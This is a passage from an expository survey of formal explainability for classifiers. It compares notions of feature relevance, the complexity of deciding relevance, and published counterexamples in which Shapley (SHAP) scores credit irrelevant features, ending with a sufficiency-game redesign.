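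### Irrelevance by Hamming distance

Contrastive explanations are sets of changes, so their sizes are Hamming distances from the instance. This suggests four ways to call feature i irrelevant to a prediction:

- Single change: no change to i alone alters the class.
- Smallest change: i belongs to no set of changes that alters the class with as few features as possible.
- Subset-minimal change: i belongs to no contrastive explanation. This is local irrelevance.
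- Radius r: i belongs to no contrastive explanation with r features or fewer.

The first three criteria are special cases of the fourth. A radius of 1 gives the single-change criterion, and a radius of m, the total number of features, gives the subset-minimal one. If d is the distance from the instance to the nearest input with a different class, a radius of d gives the smallest-change criterion, and at any smaller radius every feature is irrelevant. Increasing the radius can only add contrastive explanations, so a feature that is irrelevant at one radius is irrelevant at every smaller one. Local irrelevance therefore implies irrelevance to the smallest change, which implies that changing the feature alone never changes the class.

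The table compares the criteria at two instances of the four-feature classifier. It also includes a classifier from Huang and colleagues that returns 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and does not use the fourth.

| Classifier and instance | Contrastive explanations | Irrelevant by single change | Irrelevant by smallest change | Locally irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature, (0,0,1,1) | {4}, {1,3} | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
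| Four-feature, (0,0,1,0) | {4}, {1,2,3} | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Two out of three, (1,1,1,1) | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every feature in the last row is irrelevant under the single-change criterion, because no single change alters the class. Methods that hide one feature at a time fail on (1 OR 1) for the same reason. The smallest-change criterion avoids this problem, but it excludes features 1 and 3 in the first row because changing feature 4 alone alters the class. If feature 4 were a loan applicant's age, the applicant couldn't change it and would want to know about {1,3}. The subset-minimal criterion includes both {4} and {1,3}. But it also counts contrastive explanations with dozens of features, which would be little use to an applicant, so a limited radius may be more practical. Feature 2 is irrelevant at every radius for (0,0,1,1) but becomes relevant at radius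 3 for (0,0,1,0).

When a feature has more than two values, calling it necessary is also ambiguous, since it could mean that some change to the feature alters the class or that every change does. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a classifier that recommends an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would recommend the mountains, but if the friend liked climbing, it would still recommend the cinema. The activity is therefore necessary in Capdevielle and Cifuentes's sense, which requires only one change that alters the class.

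Under the stricter requirement, this prediction has no explanation, because the recommendation is still the cinema after some changes to the temperature, some changes to the activity, and some changes to both. The paper proves that no method can meet the stricter requirement and explain every prediction of every classifier. Contrastive explanations use the weaker requirement, so they exist whenever the classifier isn't constant.

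### Minimal adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva connect local irrelevance with adversarial examples, which they represent by the set of features that change. They show in Proposition 1 that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature j, another changes only some of the same features and leaves j unchanged. This is because the first example contains a subset-minimal adversarial example, which is a contrastive explanation and so can't contain an irrelevant feature.

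If changing a set of features changes the class, changing the same set without the irrelevant feature j may not. At the instance (0,1,0,1), the four-feature classifier returns 1 and feature 2 is irrelevant. Changing features 1, 2 and 4 gives (1,0,0,0), which has class 0, but changing only features 1 and 4 gives (1,1,0,0), which has class 1. Changing feature 1 alone or feature 4 alone also changes the class to 0, as the proposition implies.

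Proposition 2 states that a feature is "included in some (minimal) adversarial example" exactly when it is relevant. The brackets leave the meaning of "minimal" unclear. The proposition is true only if "minimal" means subset-minimal, because the subset-minimal adversarial examples are exactly the contrastive explanations. It is false if any adversarial example counts, because changing features 2 and 4 alters the class at (0,0,1,1) although feature 2 is irrelevant. It is also false if "minimal" means having the fewest changes, because features 1 and 3 are relevant but the only smallest change is to feature 4 alone.

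Neither subset-minimal nor smallest adversarial examples contain irrelevant features, by the corollary just before the proposition. Only subset-minimal examples contain all the relevant features.

### Responsibility

A feature's responsibility score depends on how many other features must change before changing it can alter the class. A contingency set for feature i is a set of other features that can be changed without altering the class, but such that changing i as well then alters it. The responsibility of i is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set, or zero if it has none. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) applies this idea to classifiers, where a contingency set can be empty or contain every feature except i.

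At (0,0,1,1), changing feature 4 alone alters the class, so its contingency set is empty and its responsibility is 1. Changing feature 1 alters the class only after feature 3 has changed, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Feature 2's only witness pair is (1,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Changing the instance to (1,0,0,0) already alters the class, so no contingency set exists for feature 2 and its responsibility is 0.

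These scores agree with local irrelevance, but responsibility scores don't always. A relevant feature always has positive responsibility, because it belongs to some contrastive explanation and the other features in that explanation form a contingency set. But an irrelevant feature can also have positive responsibility. At (0,1,0,1), changing features 1 and 4 together leaves the class at 1, and changing feature 2 as well makes it 0. Feature 2 therefore has a responsibility of 1/3, even though it belongs to no contrastive explanation. Zero responsibility is a stricter condition than local irrelevance but a weaker one than functional irrelevance, since feature 2 has zero responsibility at (0,0,1,1) although the classifier depends on it. Dividing 1 by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains the feature would give a score that is zero exactly for the locally irrelevant features.

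When features have many values, any feature that can change the class on its own has a responsibility of 1, even if only one of its hundred other values does so. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a generalised score that is lower when fewer of the feature's values change the class, and that still divides by the size of the contingency set plus one. Like the original, it requires only queries to the classifier, but *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it takes a lot of computation because the definition involves all subsets of the features.

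### How hard it is to decide relevance

Necessity is easy to test, even for a black box, by changing the feature to each of its other values and checking whether the class changes. For a binary feature, this takes one query besides the one for the instance itself. Local relevance is harder to test because it depends on combinations of changes.

An auditor who can only query the classifier needs far fewer queries when the radius is limited. With thirty binary features, 4,525 inputs differ from the instance in one to three features. At a thousand queries a second, the auditor can check them all in less than five seconds and determine exactly which features are relevant within radius 3. Radius 5 requires at most 174,436 queries, or about three minutes, compared with twelve days for the whole feature space.

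A witness pair isn't enough to prove that a feature is relevant to a single prediction. Showing that {1,3} is a contrastive explanation at (0,0,1,1) requires checking that changing both features changes the class and that changing either alone doesn't. This takes four queries, including one for the instance itself, and a contrastive explanation with k binary features takes 2ᵏ.

Having the model's formula or diagram helps for some families of classifier. In a decision tree, each path to a different class gives a set of features whose conditions the instance fails. The minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations, so a tree has no more contrastive explanations than leaves. Capdevielle and Cifuentes use this to find all the relevant features in time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size. Their method also covers numerical features, and they find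 all the necessary features in linear time.

More detailed questions are hard even for trees. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that deciding whether a given group of features occurs together in some abductive explanation is NP-complete. Counting the abductive explanations that contain a feature is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

The table compares functional and local relevance for three kinds of classifier. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and it tests each feature at most once on any path.

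| Classifier | Functional relevance | Local relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | Not known to take polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Formula in disjunctive normal form | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that ask whether something exists that passes a test on every possible input, and most researchers think it is larger than NP. For formulas in disjunctive normal form, it therefore seems harder to determine whether a feature matters to one prediction than whether it matters anywhere. This is because two inputs are enough to prove functional relevance, while local relevance requires a sufficient set, which involves a claim about every input that agrees with the instance on that set.

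In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the class, so it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient. One keeps the features in the set fixed and sets all the others to their lowest values, then to their highest. If both inputs get the same class, so does every input in between, and the set is sufficient. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is still NP-hard, because there can be exponentially many sets to check.

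Their algorithm uses a SAT solver to propose sets that contain the feature being tested. If a proposed set is sufficient but stops being sufficient when the feature is removed, the feature is relevant. Otherwise, the algorithm rules out that set along with others. For the two-out-of-three classifier, the algorithm can prove that feature 1 is relevant with its second proposal, {1,2}. For feature 4, it can run out of candidates after five proposals, which proves the feature irrelevant.

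### Explanations from a sample of queries

If checking the whole feature space takes too long, one can apply the same definitions to a sample of inputs whose classes are known. A set of features is sufficient if every input in the sample that agrees with the instance on those features has the same class as the instance. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) note in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that checking this takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of features, whatever the classifier. Finding all the contrastive explanations is also fast, since there can't be more of them than inputs in the sample.

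But the answers can make a relevant feature look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look relevant. Amgoud and colleagues give an example of the first error, using an exclusive-or classifier and a sample that contains only (0,0) and (0,1). In this sample, x2 = 0 guarantees the class of (0,0), so feature 1 looks irrelevant. In the full feature space, changing feature 1 alone changes the class.

The opposite error appears in a sample that Marques-Silva uses as an illustration. The instance is (1,1,1,1).

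| Input | Class | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 1, 2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 1, 4 |
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 3, 4 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 | None |

The contrastive explanations for this sample are {1,2} and {1,4}, so features 1, 2 and 4 count as relevant. But the class equals x1 in every row, and if the classifier returns x1, features 2 and 4 are irrelevant at every instance. They look relevant only because the sample lacks (0,1,1,1), the input that differs from the instance in feature 1 alone. Unlike a witness pair, a contrastive explanation found in a sample proves little until someone has also queried the inputs that change only some of its features.

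Amgoud and colleagues studied what any sample-based method can achieve, using ten axioms. Four of them conflict:

- Feasibility: an explanation consists of feature values that the instance has.
- Success: every prediction gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: if one drops any feature from an explanation, some input in the sample with a different class fits what remains.
- Coherence: no possible input fits explanations for two different classes.

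A sample of four inputs shows the conflict. Let (0,0,0) and (1,0,1) have class 0, and let (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) have class 1. The input (1,0,0) differs from (0,0,0) only in feature 1, so any explanation of (0,0,0) must include x1 = 0. That condition alone excludes both inputs of class 1, so an irreducible explanation includes nothing else. In the same way, the only explanation of (1,1,1) is x2 = 1. But the input (0,1,0), which isn't in the sample, fits both explanations, and it can't have both classes.

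Explanations that cover the whole feature space never contradict one another in this way. A method that uses a sample can regain coherence by giving up irreducibility, but its explanations may then contain unneeded features, so they no longer show which features are irrelevant.

### Constraints between features

Sufficient sets normally have to hold for every input in the feature space, including impossible ones such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. Excluding impossible inputs amounts to using a sample that contains all the possible ones, but then functional irrelevance no longer implies local irrelevance.

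*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, by Cooper and Amgoud, gives the example of a classifier that returns 1 exactly when x1 = 0 and ignores x2. Suppose the input (1,0) is impossible. Then every possible input with x2 = 0 also has x1 = 0, so at the instance (0,0), x2 = 0 is enough to guarantee the class, just as x1 = 0 is. Feature 2 is therefore relevant to this prediction even though the classifier ignores it. Conditional Shapley values can credit an unused feature for much the same reason.

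Cooper and Amgoud call the second explanation superfluous. To remove it, they compare which possible inputs each explanation covers. The condition x1 = 0 covers (0,0) and (0,1), while x2 = 0 covers only (0,0). They discard any explanation whose inputs are a proper subset of another's, so only x1 = 0 remains.

This doesn't help with exact duplicates. If x2 always equals x1, the two conditions cover the same inputs, and neither eliminates the other. Cooper and Amgoud also define a version that keeps one explanation from each group covering the same inputs, but the choice is arbitrary, so it may keep the feature that the classifier ignores. Accounting for the constraints also makes explanations considerably harder to compute.

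Constraints can also affect Hamming distances. If a colour is encoded as four yes/no indicators, changing just one of them always produces an impossible input, so at radius 1 the colour looks irrelevant even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

### Real-valued features

Huang and Marques-Silva exclude real-valued features from their results on adversarial examples. The definitions still apply to such features but can become uninformative. For example, a linear classifier might return 1 when a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold. If the features can take any real value, a large enough change to any feature with a non-zero weight can alter the class. Every such feature is therefore necessary at every instance, however small its weight, and the only abductive explanation contains all of them. Local irrelevance then coincides with functional irrelevance, so it is the same for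 every prediction.

Hamming distance causes this problem because it ignores the size of each change. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes distance-restricted explanations, which consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance and can use other measures of distance. Researchers can also find these explanations with existing tools for testing adversarial robustness, which has made larger neural networks easier to explain.

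But a larger radius can now make a relevant feature irrelevant, which cannot happen with Hamming distance. Suppose a classifier returns 0 if x1 is at least 2, or if x1 and x2 are both at least 1, and returns 1 otherwise. The instance is (0,0). If each feature can move by at most 1, changing the class requires changing both features, so both are relevant. If each can move by up to 2, changing x1 alone is enough and changing x2 alone never works, so feature 2 becomes irrelevant.

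Another option is to divide each feature's range into a few intervals. A decision tree's thresholds provide the right intervals, as Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out, but someone has to choose the intervals for a black box. When Capdevielle and Cifuentes trained trees on Californian house prices with three intervals per feature, average occupancy ranked second by the number of inputs at which it was necessary. Longitude and latitude gained importance with more intervals, and the two researchers suspect that three were too coarse to pick out wealthy neighbourhoods.

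Real-valued outputs require a similar choice. *Logic-Based Explainability* extends the definitions to models that return a number by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ. In its example, the output is 1/2 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it is 9/2 if x2 = 0 and 9/4 if x2 = 1. The instance is (1,1,2). Which features are relevant depends on δ:

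| δ | Contrastive explanation | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | {1} | 1 |
| From 1/2 to just below 7/4 | {1,3} | 1, 3 |
| From 7/4 to just below 4 | {1,2,3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 or more | None | None |

The survey sets δ to 1/2 and reports that only feature 1 is relevant. But under its definition, a difference of 1/2 doesn't count as a change, so feature 3 is also relevant.

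## Counterexamples: irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values, 2023 to 2026

At the instance (0,0,1,1), feature 2 of the four-feature classifier is locally irrelevant, because it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. But its SHAP score is −1/64, while features 1, 3 and 4 score 13/192, 13/192 and 85/192. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) began a series of papers that collect cases like this, many of them more striking, and conclude that Shapley values are a poor foundation for explaining classifiers.

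In all these examples, the features are independent and every input is equally likely. A coalition's average output is therefore the same in the conditional and interventional games, so the dispute over correlated features doesn't arise.

### Two small trees

The smallest example is a regression tree (a decision tree that returns a number) with two binary features. It belongs to a family of models that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) describe in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. The output is 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. The instance is (1,1).

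| Coalition | Outputs to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/4 to the empty coalition and takes 1/4 away from {2}. Each contribution has a weight of 1/2, so feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition and nothing to {1}, so it scores 1/4.

Yet x1 = 1 guarantees the output of 1 by itself, and the only minimal set of changes that alters the output is changing x1 alone. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant, so the scores are reversed as a measure of relevance to this prediction. The error can also be arbitrarily large, because if the outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α instead of −1/2 and 3/2, feature 1 still scores 0 and feature 2 scores α.

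With three features, fixing one irrelevant feature can lower the average output while fixing another raises it. Let x1 and x2 be binary, and let x3 take the values 0, 1 and 2. A tree again returns 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it returns 4 when x2 = 0 and 7 when x2 = 1. The instance is (1,1,2). The average output over all twelve inputs is 17/12. Fixing x2 = 1 raises it to 5/3, fixing x3 = 2 lowers it to 1/2, and fixing both also gives 1/2. Fixing x1 = 1 makes the average 1, whichever other features are fixed. The Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, about 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Again, the only relevant feature, feature 1, is the only one with a Shapley value of zero.

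This second tree is open to objection if its outputs are classes. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are labels for four kinds of loan, their average means nothing, and different labels would give different scores. The two-feature tree has the same problem if its outputs are labels. Renaming −1/2 and 3/2 as 0 and 2 changes the score of feature 1 from 0 to −1/4, although the tree still sorts inputs into the same three classes. Létoffé and colleagues accept that examples with numeric classes can look artificial. The objection doesn't apply to regression models, whose outputs really are numbers, or to classifiers with only two classes, where the average is the proportion of inputs in class 1.

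### Boolean classifiers of any size

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such cases exist for Boolean classifiers with every number of features from three up. One of their examples can be read as a lending rule in which a bank approves applicants who have a steady income (x1) and either a clean credit record (x2) or a guarantor (x3). An applicant who has a guarantor but neither a steady income nor a clean record is the instance (0,0,1), and the bank refuses the loan.

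The bank refuses any applicant without a steady income, so the credit record and the guarantor are irrelevant to this refusal. But the Shapley values are −5/12 for income, −1/24 for the credit record and 1/12 for the guarantor. The bank approves 3/8 of all possible applicants and 1/2 of those with a guarantor, so having a guarantor raises the average approval rate.

The general construction starts with two different classifiers, g and h, on the same features. h returns 1 whenever g does. The combined classifier adds a feature, z, and returns g's class if z = 0 and h's class if z = 1. In the lending rule, g requires both an income and a clean record, h requires only an income, and z is the guarantor. The instance has z = 1 and any values of the other features for which h returns 0.

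The feature z is irrelevant because any set of features that includes z and guarantees class 0 still guarantees it without z. Since z = 1, the other features in the set must guarantee that h returns 0. Then g returns 0 too, because g never returns 1 where h returns 0. The class is therefore 0 whatever the value of z.

The score of z is nevertheless positive. Adding z to a coalition raises its value by half the average of h − g over the inputs that agree with the instance on the coalition. This amount is never negative, and it is positive for the empty coalition because h returns 1 somewhere that g doesn't. The contributions therefore can't cancel.

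A similar construction gives a relevant feature a score of zero. Suppose a classifier returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1,1,1), the sets {1,2} and {2,3} each guarantee class 1, so feature 1 is relevant. Adding feature 1 raises the value of the coalition {2} by 1/4, lowers that of {3} by 1/4, and changes no other coalition's value, so its score is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva generalise this by replacing x2 and x3 with two copies of any non-constant function, each with its own features. If both copies have the same input values at the instance, the contributions of the feature that selects between them cancel in pairs, and its score is zero.

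An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if the system is on and exactly one of its three sensors has tripped. The system is on, no sensor has tripped, and the alarm is silent. With no sensor tripped, the alarm would be silent whether the system was on or off, so being on is irrelevant. Tripping any one sensor would set off the alarm, so all three sensors are necessary. But being on scores 11/64, or about 0.17, and each sensor scores −23/192, or about −0.12. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree that computes the same function with the features' values relabelled.

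The gap widens as the number of sensors grows. With ten sensors, the irrelevant feature ("being on") has a Shapley value of about 0.090, and each sensor, a necessary feature, has a value of about −0.0095. The irrelevant feature's value is more than nine times as large in absolute terms.

### How common the mismatches are

These constructions show that mismatches exist at every size, but give little indication of how common they are. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least about 2^(2^(n−1)) functions of n features have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero Shapley value. With five features, that is about 65,500 functions out of 4.3 billion. They describe their bounds as loose, and with four features the bound is only about 250 functions, while the true number is 65,320.

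That true number comes from an exhaustive search. Marques-Silva and Huang computed every score and every abductive explanation for all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features, at each of the sixteen instances. The table gives the share of functions that have each kind of mismatch at one or more instances. Scores are compared by absolute value.

| Mismatch | Share of functions |
|---|---|
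| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% |

These percentages overstate how often someone would meet a mismatch, because each function has sixteen instances at which one could occur. An irrelevant feature had the highest score at 1,664 of the 1,048,544 instances, or about one in 630. The search found 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outscoring a relevant one, so this happened at no more than about a tenth of the instances. The search also weights every function equally, while the models people use are a small and unusual selection.

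Huang and Marques-Silva therefore tested other models too. For *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes/no features. For *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, they used two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether a melon is ripe, and built five decision diagrams from public datasets. The table shows how often an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one.

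| Model | Inputs tested | Share of inputs with the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Trees trained on six datasets | 3,200 | 3.1% to 59.4%, depending on the dataset |
| Meningitis tree | 768 | 19.7% |
| Melon tree | 486 | 16.9% |
| Five decision diagrams | 866 | 11.5% to 33.3%, depending on the diagram |

In the first group, the mismatch affected more than half the inputs in three of the six datasets, but no relevant feature scored zero.

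One patient in the meningitis tree example is over five years old, has not vomited, lives in a rural area and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and the lack of vomiting together guarantee the tree's answer, and so do age and rural residence. The lack of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −0.1428, larger in magnitude than those of vomiting and place of residence, which are 0.0449 each. The paper also lists neck stiffness as relevant, but it belongs to neither combination. For two other patients, place of residence is relevant but has a reported Shapley value of zero.

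All these tests treat every input as equally likely, which isn't true of real patients or applicants. The scores depend on this assumption, although relevance does not. In the four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1), feature 2 has only one non-zero contribution, to the empty coalition. If the features are independent, that contribution is minus the probability of the input (1,1,0,0). That probability is 1/16 when all inputs are equally likely. If it were one in a million, feature 2 would score minus one in four million, which would still count as a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature but would be too small to mislead anyone. The percentages for rankings could rise or fall under a realistic distribution.

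Replacing the average with a single baseline doesn't avoid the problem. With (1,1,0,0) as the baseline, feature 2 scores −1/4 instead of −1/64. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva report that they found far more mismatches among Boolean classifiers in their first experiments with baselines than with averages.

The tests also use exact scores, which the SHAP software only estimates, so its users face estimation errors as well. Huang and Marques-Silva found that the software ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs in the first row of the table.

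### Continuous models

The outputs of the trees and Boolean classifiers all jump. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers use such limits to make models robust to adversarial examples, which raises the question of whether the limits also rule out misleading scores.

Létoffé and colleagues show that they don't. One of their models has two features that take any value from 0 to 2, and its output can be written as

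1 + k(x1 − 1)

where the slope k depends on x2 and on which side of 1 the value of x1 lies:

| | x2 at most 1 | x2 above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 1 | k = 1 | k = 1 + 7(x2 − 1) |
| x1 above 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 − x2 |

The instance is (1,1). When x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so feature 2 is irrelevant. It affects only how steeply the output moves away from 1 as x1 changes. The slopes are chosen to give the four coalitions the same values as in the two-feature tree (3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1). The scores are therefore the same, 0 for the relevant feature and 1/4 for the irrelevant one.

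The function still has kinks where the slope changes. Létoffé and colleagues sketch a way to smooth them by substituting polynomials that keep the averages the same in a very thin strip around each kink. This can give the function any number of derivatives, so smoothness doesn't prevent the mismatch either.

### No axiom is broken

The Shapley value satisfies all its axioms in each of these examples. In the two-feature tree, the scores of 0 and 1/4 add up to 1 − 3/4, as efficiency requires. Feature 2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it isn't a null player, and the null player axiom doesn't require it to score zero. The dummy axiom for features doesn't either, since the tree depends on x2 whenever x1 = 0.

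For classifiers with classes 0 and 1, three kinds of irrelevance form a chain. Assume that the features are independent and that every input has a positive probability. Then, at any instance,

functionally irrelevant ⇒ null player ⇒ locally irrelevant.

The first implication is that a functionally irrelevant feature i is a null player. Fixing xᵢ doesn't change the output, and because the features are independent, it doesn't change the probabilities of the other features' values either. Adding i to a coalition therefore leaves the coalition's average output unchanged.

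The second implication is that a null player is locally irrelevant. Suppose i is a null player, and let S be a sufficient set that contains i. Every input that agrees with the instance on S has the instance's class, so the value of S, which is the average output over those inputs, equals that class, 0 or 1. Removing i doesn't change this value. An average of zeros and ones can equal 0 or 1 only if every input with positive probability gives that same output. Since all inputs have positive probability, S without i still guarantees the class. Removing i from any sufficient set therefore leaves a sufficient set, which is the condition for local irrelevance.

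The converse of the first implication can fail if some feature has three or more values. In the earlier classifier with one binary and one three-valued feature, the binary feature is a null player at (0,0), although flipping it changes the class at other inputs. If all features are binary, every null player is functionally irrelevant.

The converse of the second implication fails even for binary features. Feature 2 of the four-feature classifier is locally irrelevant at (0,0,1,1), but it isn't a null player because fixing x2 = 0 lowers the average output from 7/16 to 6/16.

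With more than two numeric classes, the second implication can fail, because different outputs can happen to average to the instance's class. Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, each equally likely, and the classifier returns 1, 0 and 2 respectively. At the instance 0, the class and the average output are both 1. The feature is therefore a null player and its Shapley value is zero, although it is the only feature and changing it always changes the class.

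The chain explains both kinds of mismatch in Boolean classifiers. A locally irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value because it needn't be a null player. A locally relevant feature is never a null player, so if its Shapley value is zero, its positive and negative contributions must have cancelled out, as in the example of the two buskers.

For Boolean classifiers, the dummy axiom guarantees a Shapley value of zero only for functionally irrelevant features. Huang and Marques-Silva want locally irrelevant features to have a value of zero too. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of irrelevance should require a zero, and calculating Shapley values cannot settle it.

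### Whether the scores mislead

The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. The reviews and discussion are public, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading them. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

A doctor or loan officer who looks at the features with the largest SHAP scores may study ones that make no difference to the prediction and overlook ones that do. Marques-Silva and Huang think this makes the scores unsafe in high-risk fields such as medicine. They also point out that early advocates promised more than the mathematics supports. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for example, promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". On an ordinary reading, the guarantor has no influence on the bank's refusal, since the bank would have refused the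 applicant without one.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva reject critics' suggestion that SHAP scores and abductive explanations simply measure different things. They argue that giving an all-important feature a score of zero and a useless one the highest score would mislead people, whatever the scores were taken to mean, and add that "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". Defining relevance by only the smallest sufficient sets, instead of all the minimal ones, wouldn't make an irrelevant feature relevant, because every smallest set is also minimal.

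But SHAP scores have a definite meaning. By efficiency, they divide up the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output, while abductive explanations identify what guarantees the output. If someone learns an applicant's features one at a time, in random order, and revises the expected output after each, a feature's score is the average revision made on learning it.

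For the applicant with the guarantor, the revision makes sense. An observer who knows nothing about an applicant expects approval with a probability of 3/8. Learning of the guarantor raises this to 1/2. If the observer already knows that the applicant has no clean record, the guarantor raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2. If the observer already knows that the applicant has no steady income, the guarantor makes no difference. The score of 1/12 is a weighted average of these changes. Unlike a score of zero, it shows that the guarantor counted in the applicant's favour, even though it couldn't make up for the missing income.

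Feature 2 of the four-feature classifier works the same way on a smaller scale. When feature 2 comes first, the average falls by 1/16, because x2 = 0 rules out the input (1,1,0,0), which has class 1. In any other position, the value of an earlier feature has already ruled out that input, so feature 2 doesn't change the average. Feature 2 comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is −1/64.

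This defence works if the reader is asking about the difference from the average, but a technician who wants to know why the alarm is silent is probably asking something else. The power switch being on has the highest score because it doubles the proportion of inputs that set off the alarm, from 3/16 to 3/8. Its positive sign correctly shows that it makes the alarm more likely to sound. But a technician who reads the size of a score as importance will check the power switch first, even though switching the system off wouldn't change the output. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the sign doesn't justify the score, because the feature plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction, and they are right where the technician's question is concerned.

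The defence is weaker for relevant features that score zero. In the two-feature tree, learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes before learning x2 and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes after. Zero is the correct average of these changes, but it doesn't show that feature 1 had any effect, let alone that it determines the output completely. Listing the separate contributions would reveal this, although with m features there are 2^(m−1) contributions per feature.

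Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values because every coalition is counted, and that explanations should leave some coalitions out. In a classifier with two classes, once a coalition is sufficient to guarantee the prediction, adding more features to it doesn't change the classifier's average output. A feature's entire score therefore comes from coalitions that don't yet guarantee the prediction, where adding an irrelevant feature can still change that average.

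Changing the game can make the scores harder to compute, however. Algorithms can compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, but deciding whether a feature is locally relevant is NP-complete for the same circuits. Computing a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so, as Huang and Marques-Silva point out, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score for these circuits unless P = NP. The same argument shows, without needing an example, that SHAP scores must disagree with local relevance for some of these circuits unless P = NP.

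## Games redesigned so that irrelevance and a zero score coincide, 2024 to 2026

The definition of the Shapley value doesn't specify which game to build from a classifier, so one can keep the Shapley value and change the value function to make every locally irrelevant feature score zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) do this in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. They attribute the misleading scores to valuing a coalition by the model's average output, and propose a game that doesn't use averages.

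### The sufficiency game

In the sufficiency game, a coalition is worth 1 if it is a sufficient set, meaning that fixing its features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction. Otherwise it is worth 0. The empty coalition is worth 0, and the set of all features is worth 1.

This makes an explanation resemble a vote, with features as voters and sufficient sets as winning coalitions. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik used the Shapley value to measure power in committees. If members join a coalition in random order, a member's power is the probability that their joining turns it from losing to winning. Similarly, if someone fixes the features one at a time in random order, a feature's score is the probability that the prediction becomes certain when that feature is fixed.

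For the four-feature classifier at (0,0,1,1), a sufficient set must contain feature 4 and at least one of features 1 and 3. This is the glove market again, with feature 4 as the only left glove and features 1 and 3 as the two right gloves. Features 1, 3 and 4 can be added in six orders. Feature 4 completes a sufficient set in the four orders where it isn't first, and features 1 and 3 do so in one order each. Feature 4 therefore scores 2/3, features 1 and 3 score 1/6 each, and feature 2 scores 0.

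A feature scores zero in this game exactly when it is locally irrelevant. The proof has two steps:

- The null players are exactly the locally irrelevant features. A feature is locally irrelevant exactly when removing it from any sufficient set leaves a sufficient set, which in this game means that adding it never changes a coalition's value.
- Only null players score zero. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative, and contributions can't cancel as they did for the two buskers.

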